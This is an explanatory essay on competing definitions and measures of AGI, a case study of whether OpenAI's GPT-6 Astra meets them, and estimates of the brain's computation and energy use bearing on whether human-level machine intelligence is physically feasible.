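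Speed is not one of DeepMind's ten faculties. The researchers accept that speed matters and want evaluators to measure it for every faculty, but they point out that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Under the CHC definition, which scores speed, a company could in principle gain a few points towards AGI by buying faster chips. DeepMind's "generation" faculty includes motor control, the ability to direct a body or a robot's actuators, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. Including it fits the argument that some of what people call physical ability is cognitive.

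The larger difference is that DeepMind's researchers would compare the system with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, they would work out what share of these adults the system beats. They want the tasks to stay private and outsiders to check the results. Each system would get a profile of ten percentiles and no total score, so the averaging problem doesn't come up.

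One of the example profiles is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. The typical adult would not meet this standard. Half of all adults are above the median on any one faculty, but not the same half for each. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger.

The two groups also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of a model that looks things up, because searching can hide an unreliable memory. DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that this is awkward, since a calculator doesn't make a person more intelligent, and suggest at least giving the human volunteers the same tools.

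The profiles published so far describe hypothetical systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* judges existing tests inadequate, partly because many are public and may have got into training data. In March 2026 the company announced a competition of the same name, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Those are half of the ten faculties, so a complete profile of a real model would have needed much new work.

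### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Intelligence tests work on people because mental abilities are correlated. Repeating digits backwards has little use in itself, but people who do it well also tend to reason well, so psychologists can use it to help assess reasoning ability. A pocket computer can reverse a million digits, but that isn't evidence that it reasons well. Interpreting a machine's test score like a person's requires evidence that similar correlations hold among machines.

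Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlation between people's scores on different tests, and that a long list of abilities would not be enough to show it. He looked for similar correlations in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the parts of the test. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, coding and two kinds of mathematics, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. In people, the figure is usually 40–60%.

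General intelligence, in the statistical sense of a factor common to many tests, appears stronger in AI models than in humans, but this may be because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. The scores of toddlers and teenagers tested together would also correlate very strongly, simply because of age. Krakauer acknowledges this, and adds that companies train their models on much of the same text and design them with known benchmarks in mind. When he split the models by period, on four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. As he says, four models are far too few to establish anything, but the drop is what one would expect if skills that used to improve together had begun to improve separately.

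There is more direct evidence that a test can measure different abilities in people and in models. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a standard test of reasoning in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most humans when given the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, above most humans, when given the same puzzles as written descriptions. An engineer also found that models did much worse on another set of visual puzzles when the grids were enlarged, even though the logic stayed the same. Both sets of puzzles test reasoning in people with normal sight, but to a large extent they tested how well those models could perceive the puzzles.

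One reply is that a definition of AGI only has to specify what a system can do. DeepMind's researchers say their taxonomy is neutral about mechanism. If AGI means matching people on a set of abilities, then a system that can't read a diagram lacks one of them, whatever the cause. This is a good defense of the definition, but most people are interested in the score because they want to infer how the system will do at something else, and the reply doesn't help them do that. DeepMind's researchers accept that they still need evidence about how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Todd suspects that even 100 points on the CHC scale wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

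*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a strength and a gap in the CHC approach. The strength is that psychologists settled the broad structure before anyone applied it to AI, so a company can't drop the domains in which its model does badly. The gap is that a system could in theory pass the tests in every domain because its developers had prepared it for each one, yet fail to cope with conditions unlike any it has met before.

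### Reward across every possible environment

A definition could rule out that kind of preparation by requiring success in environments that nobody chose in advance. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the most general version of this idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as "an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed it as a formula.

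An agent, in their sense, is anything that acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. An environment is a program that decides what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. A maze is one example and a game of chess is another. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

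Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the list of environments is endless and, more fundamentally, because K(μ) can't be computed in general. To find K(μ), one would have to try all the shorter programs and see whether any produces the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. A search can improve its estimate of K(μ) by finding shorter programs, but in general it can't establish that it has found the shortest. This is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". They proposed a practical version. The natural approach is to draw a random sample of short programs, run the agent in each for a limited time and average the rewards. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which AGI Society lists among the proposed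 tests of AGI, also generates interactive environments automatically, and it allows for agents that work at different speeds.

Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Mathematics provides a partial defence. Giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a finite total, and since there are only so many short programs, any workable weights must approach zero as programs get longer. But the weights don't have to halve with each extra bit of program length. The length of the shortest program for an environment also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores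 higher.

For questions about AGI, a bigger drawback is that human life is probably a very complicated environment and therefore gets very little weight. The ability to do every job on Earth could add almost nothing to a machine's score compared with skill at tiny abstract puzzles. Legg and Hutter didn't want a measure centred on humans because they hoped to compare any two agents. As a result, the formula ranks agents but doesn't set a threshold for AGI. Finding that threshold would require testing a person in the same environments.

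The formula also sets no limit on how much computation an agent may use. The measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner, which considers every program that could explain what it has seen so far. No physical computer could run AIXI, so none could reach the best possible score, even in principle. This has no bearing on whether AGI is feasible, because people aren't perfect learners either.

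### Skill relative to experience

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition closer to how people judge each other: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, it rises with the skill a system reaches and the unfamiliarity of the task, and falls with the amount of built-in knowledge and practice the system needed. In his view, as Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer with enough training data can produce skill without producing any general ability to reason.

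Suppose two programs become equally good at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. They are equally intelligent by any definition based on tasks. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent and would expect it to do better if the rules changed.

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, so that nobody gains much from study. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the puzzles in the latest version are small video games in which the player has to explore and find out what the goal is. A hidden set of games guards against memorising. The organisation behind the test warns that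 even a near-perfect score, such as the one GPT-6 Astra got in one set-up in September 2026, would not by itself prove AGI.

The main difficulty with Chollet's definition is deciding what counts as experience. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If the learner is the whole training process, starting from random parameters, it is extremely inefficient compared with a child. But if the learner is the finished model, its training counts as built-in knowledge, like the knowledge a newborn baby inherits through evolution, and many models can learn a new task from a few examples in the user's message. In theory, both ways of counting should give the same result, because Chollet's definition penalises built-in knowledge as well as practice. But nobody knows how to measure the knowledge in a trained model, or the knowledge a baby inherits.

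Some people would object that learning efficiency doesn't matter, because a system that learned slowly but ended up with every human skill would still transform the economy. An employer who needs a bookkeeper doesn't care how many ledgers the bookkeeper had to study. Defenders of Chollet's view can answer that no list of skills stays complete, since firms change their methods and new jobs appear, and a system that needs millions of examples each time will always be behind. The strength of this answer depends on how fast developers can retrain their models and how often a new task is really new.

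The compute requirement for AGI is harder to estimate under a definition based on learning than under one based on tasks, especially if AGI needs a way of learning that nobody has found yet. Efficiency in Chollet's sense depends on how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it does. A program that simulates a million games between one real game and the next needs very little real practice but a great deal of computing. Cheaper hardware could therefore make a system more intelligent by this definition too, if the system can simulate its surroundings well enough to learn from the simulation.

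## One system under several definitions: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software by itself. Within days, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia said that AGI was here, and others disputed it. The episode is a good test of the definitions because everyone was arguing about the same system.

### What Brockman and Huang said

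Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree it had arrived.

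Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that announcing an era is different from reporting that a system has passed a test. People recognise eras mostly in hindsight, so Brockman's claim is hard to refute. The claim also had no contractual effect, because OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their AGI clause in April.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." The Free Press Journal reports that he credited Nvidia's hardware and said another 400,000 of its chips would come online. Nvidia profits if customers believe that its chips produce AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

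TechSpot notes that Huang had made a similar claim in March, based on an AI agent called OpenClaw. *黄仁勋发声* (龙玥, 2026) reports that when he was asked at a conference in September whether the AGI moment had come, Huang said he thought it had, and gave the example of a self-driving car. He said he needs the car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it is already superintelligent in that narrow field. But in the Google DeepMind grid, a car that only drives is a narrow system however well it drives, so the example supports a claim about narrow AI rather than AGI.

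The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10 the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, tried to supply what the two executives had left out by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It noted that none of these tests is generally accepted.

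The direct evidence was strong but incomplete. An outside organisation had run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games that grew out of François Chollet's work. OpenAI had reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something that its designers can't account for. As a stronger successor, Astra would probably do at least as well on both, but this is an inference from the earlier models' results.

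Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. Some of the tests on the Society's list would be hard to arrange for any language model. The coffee test and the Robot Student Test need a robot, and Nilsson's employment test needs a large sample of jobs. The lack of such results isn't evidence for or against the claim that Astra is AGI.

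Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The Society counts the discovery as evidence about OpenAI's work in general but not about Astra. This is right, because generality is a property of a single system. If we could combine different models' best results, a chess program, a translation program and a protein-folding program would together have counted as fairly general years ago.

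Astra deserves credit for formalising the proof. If OpenAI had sold the two models as one product, it would be fair to judge them together. The internal model's proof is also relevant to Brockman's broader belief that OpenAI as a company has reached AGI, but it can't support Huang's claim, which rested on the model OpenAI had released.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Before releasing the games, the organisers tested them on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and they report that humans can solve every game. Earlier in 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

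Astra's score depended heavily on the "harness", the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. The organisers tested Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much it reasons.

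| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on the amount of reasoning, but without it, Astra never scored above 62.7%. The most likely explanation is that Astra could work out the games but kept losing part of what it had learned. A person who could carry only a page of notes from one move to the next, and remembered nothing else, would also play worse.

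The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far. The adapter gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning and doesn't contain solutions to the games. The lower score still matters for the AGI claim, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra fell short of that. The higher score is a reasonable measure of what a customer can get from the whole product.

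In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median among players who completed it, so people who gave up don't make the comparison easier for Astra. The organisers had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded, and they acknowledge that they were wrong.

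ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Whether Astra is as efficient as a person depends on what one counts. It needed less experience of each game than a person did, if one ignores everything it learned in training. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, which would have paid human testers for nearly 1,500 game attempts at about $12.78 each, before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if priced as electricity.

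ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which is consistent with its earlier warning about high scores. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Walsh, an expert quoted in Information Age, says the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other parts of AGI.

Marcus (2026) made a similar point on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post he labelled very tentative. He was impressed that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order, since he had argued for years that AI needs something like this. But he wanted to know how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

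### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus also had a list of his own to offer. In December 2024 he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* are:

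1. Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
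5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

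A panel of judges will decide. They can allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

On September 3 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra had at least made progress on two. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth, although those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth. A later clarification of that task proposes 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requires success on all of them.

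Forrester, a market research company, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection has some merit, because Marcus and Brundage themselves say that four of the ten push the limits of the most proficient humans. To reach eight, a system has to complete at least two of those four, which very few people could do.

But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success on eight tasks would be *strong evidence* for the "general" in AGI, which leaves open whether a system that manages fewer is general. The most useful tasks for a sceptic are the ones that ordinary adults can do. If Astra couldn't follow a new film, that would be a much better argument against calling it AGI than its failure to write a prize-winning one.

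### The verdicts

On the evidence available in September 2026, the definitions give different answers about Astra.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading language models already qualify (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | Weaker models qualified before it |
| "Competent" AGI as Forrester defines it | Yes, barely | It builds tools and learns within a session |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Unclear | Nobody has tested it on the full range of ordinary mental tasks |
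| "Competent AGI" in the Google DeepMind grid | Unclear | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The evidence covers one kind of game |
| Better than humans at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Benchmark scores don't measure shares of the economy |
| Full marks on ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | It has little lasting memory |
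| The full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | No | Nothing shows originality of the kind Hassabis requires |
| Cognitive and physical work (Nilsson, Dettmers) | No | Nothing shows that it can do a cleaner's job |

Forrester's "yes" is weaker than it sounds, because the company thinks Astra has reached only the first of its four stages of AGI. To its credit, Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, well before Astra. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools, yet the first stage requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision". Many people would call such a system a good narrow tool. Forrester's "competent" stage is also a much lower standard than the level of the same name in the Google DeepMind grid.

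OpenAI's own definition is hard to apply to Astra. The company showed Astra formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. These demonstrations show that it can do such work, but not how often it makes serious mistakes, which an employer would also need to know. Even a perfect score on a computer-use test wouldn't show what share of valuable work consists of tasks like those in the test. Bauschard concludes that the evidence doesn't show that Astra outperforms humans at most valuable work, and calls it "proto-AGI".

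People disagree more deeply about memory. Forrester notes that what Astra learns in a session is lost when the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues count that as a missing ability, whatever workaround a user finds. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman says he thinks it is a detail whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in written notes, provided that it can learn and adapt to its user. Evaluators could test part of this disagreement by having Astra do a job for several weeks and checking whether its notes are good enough. If they were, the two sides could still disagree about whether the notes count as memory, but the answer would matter much less.

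Legg and Hassabis still placed AGI in the future in their October and November forecasts, which implies that neither considered GPT-6 Astra to be AGI. Newer models have come out since September, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the table no longer describes the best systems available.

### Whether the concept is incoherent or only vague

The mix of "yes", "no" and "unclear" in the table doesn't necessarily mean that AGI is an incoherent idea. Informed people may disagree about whether the same model is AGI because they are using different definitions.

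Most of the disagreement comes from differing standards and missing tests. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis use "AGI" for two very different standards, and a system can meet the lower one and fail the higher one without contradiction. In other rows, the standard is reasonably clear but nobody has done the testing. None of these definitions is incoherent, because none gives contradictory answers about the same system.

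A better explanation is that the concept is vague, and a vague concept is harder to apply near its boundary. Three grains of sand clearly aren't a heap and a truckload clearly is, but people can disagree about the amounts in between. Likewise, when the best AI systems could each do only one thing, they failed almost every definition of AGI, so it hardly mattered which one people had in mind. A machine that could do everything people can do, including physical work, would satisfy nearly all of them. Astra falls in between, and it is also very uneven, with near-perfect scores in some areas and middling ones in others. This fits Brockman's recollection that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single, obvious moment.

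If this is right, we should expect the argument to move to harder standards as systems meet the easier ones, and eventually to die down. It has already moved from conversation to learning unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. Forrester calls this moving the goalposts, which is a fair charge when people drop a test only because a machine has passed it. But the charge doesn't apply to ARC Prize, which said in advance that its test wouldn't settle the matter, or to the ten tasks, which Marcus and Brundage published 20 months before Astra.

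The heap comparison doesn't show how soon AGI will arrive, however. Even if a system is in the grey area, one that clearly qualifies could be two years away or thirty, especially if the last requirement is a robot that can clean a house. Some of the hype about AGI also comes from companies' interest in selling products rather than from the vagueness of the term.

AGI is too vague a term to be a good trigger for decisions. A narrower term worked better for OpenAI. Axios reports that before the launch, OpenAI determined that Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws could reach the "critical" level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI delayed the release for more testing and limited access to the strongest of those abilities, without first having to decide whether Astra was AGI.

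Forecasters can deal with the problem by stating a definition or giving separate dates for several. For any definition Astra meets, the compute requirement R is at most the effective compute OpenAI used to produce it, in a training run on more than 100,000 chips. That much compute was not enough by itself to meet the other definitions.

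## Whether human-level machine intelligence is physically possible

GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet some definitions of AGI, and no other machine proves that those are achievable, but the human brain does. It weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and can learn to cook, argue and do physics. Since the brain is a physical object, the laws of physics evidently allow all of this.

### The argument from the brain

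The argument has three premises: human brains think in a general way, brains are physical systems, and people could in principle build another physical system that does what a brain does. If all three are true, AGI is feasible in principle.

How much the first premise proves depends on the definition of AGI. One brain shows only that one person's abilities are physically possible. "Competent AGI" in the Google DeepMind grid needs the pooled skills of many specialists, but a hundred specialists' brains together use only 2 kilowatts, so those skills are also physically possible. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform humans. No ordinary brain shows that this is possible, though a machine that matched people and never got tired would probably qualify. For definitions that include physical work, the evidence that AGI is possible is the whole human body, not only the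 brain.

The 20 watts is also only the power needed to run a brain. Running one for the twenty years it takes to grow up uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, or $350 at ten cents each, which is still remarkably cheap. This shows that general intelligence can be run and educated on little energy. It doesn't show that inventing it would be cheap, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that could learn so much from so little, and nobody knows how to put a price on that search.

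Someone who believes that thought depends on a non-physical soul will reject the second premise. Most other doubts are about whether silicon in particular can do what the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that powerful enough computers could perform any cognitive task a brain can. Carlsmith notes that scientists widely share this assumption, and lists the philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose among those who don't.

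Lucas and Penrose start from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so the mathematician can't be following those rules. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know this about rules as complicated as the ones their own brains might follow. Penrose also suspects that the brain exploits physics that no computer can simulate. If so, AGI could still be possible, but engineers would have to build a machine that uses the same physics. Dreyfus argued that human skill can't be written down as explicit rules. That was a serious problem for the hand-written programs of the time, but it is much less of one for systems that learn from examples.

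Brains are analogue and digital computers have to round everything off, but this is a weak objection because the brain is too noisy for very fine distinctions to matter much. The studies Carlsmith collects suggest that a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, stores a few bits of information and that a neuron's voltage carries six or seven, compared with 32 bits in an ordinary computer number.

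None of this settles whether a computer would be conscious. Carlsmith's question, like most definitions of AGI, concerns only what a system does with the information it receives.

### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's work, if silicon can do it.

The method Carlsmith trusts most is counting the brain's signals. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses, or spikes, per second, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. In the simplest model, a spike just raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which takes one addition. If the precise way each signal rises and fades also matters, each spike might take about a hundred operations, so the range for processing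 spikes at synapses is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range for computing when each neuron fires is similar. Learning might only roughly double the total, because many of the chemical changes behind it happen slowly.

Earlier estimates often assumed that each neuron spikes about a hundred times per second, a rate the brain doesn't have the energy to sustain. According to a calculation in one study that Carlsmith cites, if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

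Another method starts from software that does part of the brain's job. EfficientNet-B2 labels photographs about as well as people do, using 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so roughly matching them at this one task takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale up to a whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain does comparable work and how much bigger the program would need to be to see as well as a person. The resulting estimates range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up" and compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

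The third method, based on physical limits, gives a much higher upper bound. Carlsmith only sketches the fourth, which uses the brain's internal communication. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The estimates give an amount of hardware that would be enough, but a better design might need far less. They also assume the right software, which nobody has. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had used it to build a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

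Other estimates vary enormously. Simulating every molecule in the brain might take 10⁴³ FLOP/s, though few people think so much detail is necessary. Dettmers, who now argues that AGI will not happen, put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015, as Carlsmith notes. That is a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and accepting it would give more reason for pessimism about chips.

### Energy per operation, in brains and in chips

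If a 20-watt brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it uses a hundredth of that. The table compares these figures with three Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic: the V100, which Carlsmith used as an example in 2020, and the newer H100 and B200. It prices electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | V100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
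| Speed (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| Power | 300 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Energy per operation (joules) | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| **If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s** | | | |
| Chip's energy use compared with the brain's | 150 times | 35 times | 22 times |
| Electricity to match a brain for an hour | 30 cents | 7 cents | 4 cents |
| **If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s** | | | |
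| Chip's energy use compared with the brain's | 15,000 times | 3,500 times | 2,200 times |
| Electricity to match a brain for an hour | $30 | $7 | $4 |

So chips are much less efficient than brains by this measure, but electricity is cheap enough that this hardly matters. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, an hour of electricity for the H100s needed costs less than most people in a rich country earn in an hour. The chips cost far more than the power, and they rarely reach their rated speed. At 40% utilisation, they would need to run two and a half times as long to do the same work, and the electricity bill could rise almost as much.

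Arithmetic is also only part of what a brain does. The forum post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that a brain can store about 10 terabytes, while a high-end chip can store 100 gigabytes and can fetch numbers from memory only about a thousandth as often as it can do arithmetic on them. By that estimate, matching one brain's storage would take about 100 chips, however fast each of them calculates. If they were all H100s running at full power, they would use 70 kilowatts, and the electricity would cost $7 an hour.

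If Dettmers's old estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s were right, matching a brain would take a million H100s and 700 megawatts, at $70,000 an hour. Such a machine would be physically possible but commercially useless, at least for any work an ordinary person can do. Uncertainty about the brain's computing rate therefore matters a great deal to whether AGI is feasible in practice, though it matters little to whether AGI is feasible in principle.

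### What Landauer's limit rules out

Physics does set a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the computer's entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy as the computer loses. The minimum heat per erased bit is

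E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An efficient digital circuit of the usual kind erases about 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, according to a study that Carlsmith cites. For 16-bit numbers, that is 2,048 bits, and erasing them takes at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses over 100,000 times as much energy on an average operation, partly because moving data around a chip takes energy too. Landauer's limit therefore can't explain why chips might stop improving soon. But engineers may not be able to get close to it, and Carlsmith reports that they expect conventional chips to level off at between a thousand and 100,000 times the limit for each bit erased.

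The limit applies only to erasing information. In theory, a computer could do any calculation in steps that it can undo, erasing almost nothing but using modestly more time and memory. Nobody has built a useful large computer this way, and the hardware would have to be extremely precise.

For the same reason, Landauer's limit doesn't strictly cap the brain's computing. At body temperature, 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. This becomes a cap on FLOP/s only if we assume that the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP's worth of useful work. Carlsmith finds this likely, mainly because the brain's parts waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that the brain must need at least ten molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells,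 to match one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules per second, which would limit it to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

### Whether brains have already reached a ceiling

Dettmers uses the brain to argue for the opposite conclusion. He says the food available to an animal limits how many neurons it can have. Humans raised their limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available, but then reached another limit in pregnancy, when a woman has to feed two brains. If human brains were any bigger, he says, her gut could not absorb enough to keep both alive. He concludes that human intelligence is at "a physical boundary" and that digital computers are close to the same limits.

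Dettmers cites no study for the claim about pregnancy, which is stronger than the evidence allows. Energy surely matters, since the brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy. But Carlsmith cites measurements in which the largest normal human brains are about twice the size of the smallest. If an average brain were already as big as a mother could support, the larger ones wouldn't exist. A newborn's brain is also less than a third of its adult size, so most of its growth depends on food after birth, although it already has most of its neurons. More plausibly, bigger brains needed more energy than their benefits justified for our ancestors, who often went hungry. That trade-off would change if food became plentiful.

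Even if Dettmers is right about biology, a machine doesn't have to be born or live on the energy one gut can absorb. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. If its chips needed 3,500 times as much energy per operation as a brain, it could still do as much computation as about 1,400 brains. Machines have energy limits too, but these depend on power stations, cooling and money. A limit that human brains have reached can't be a reason to think that human-level intelligence is physically impossible.

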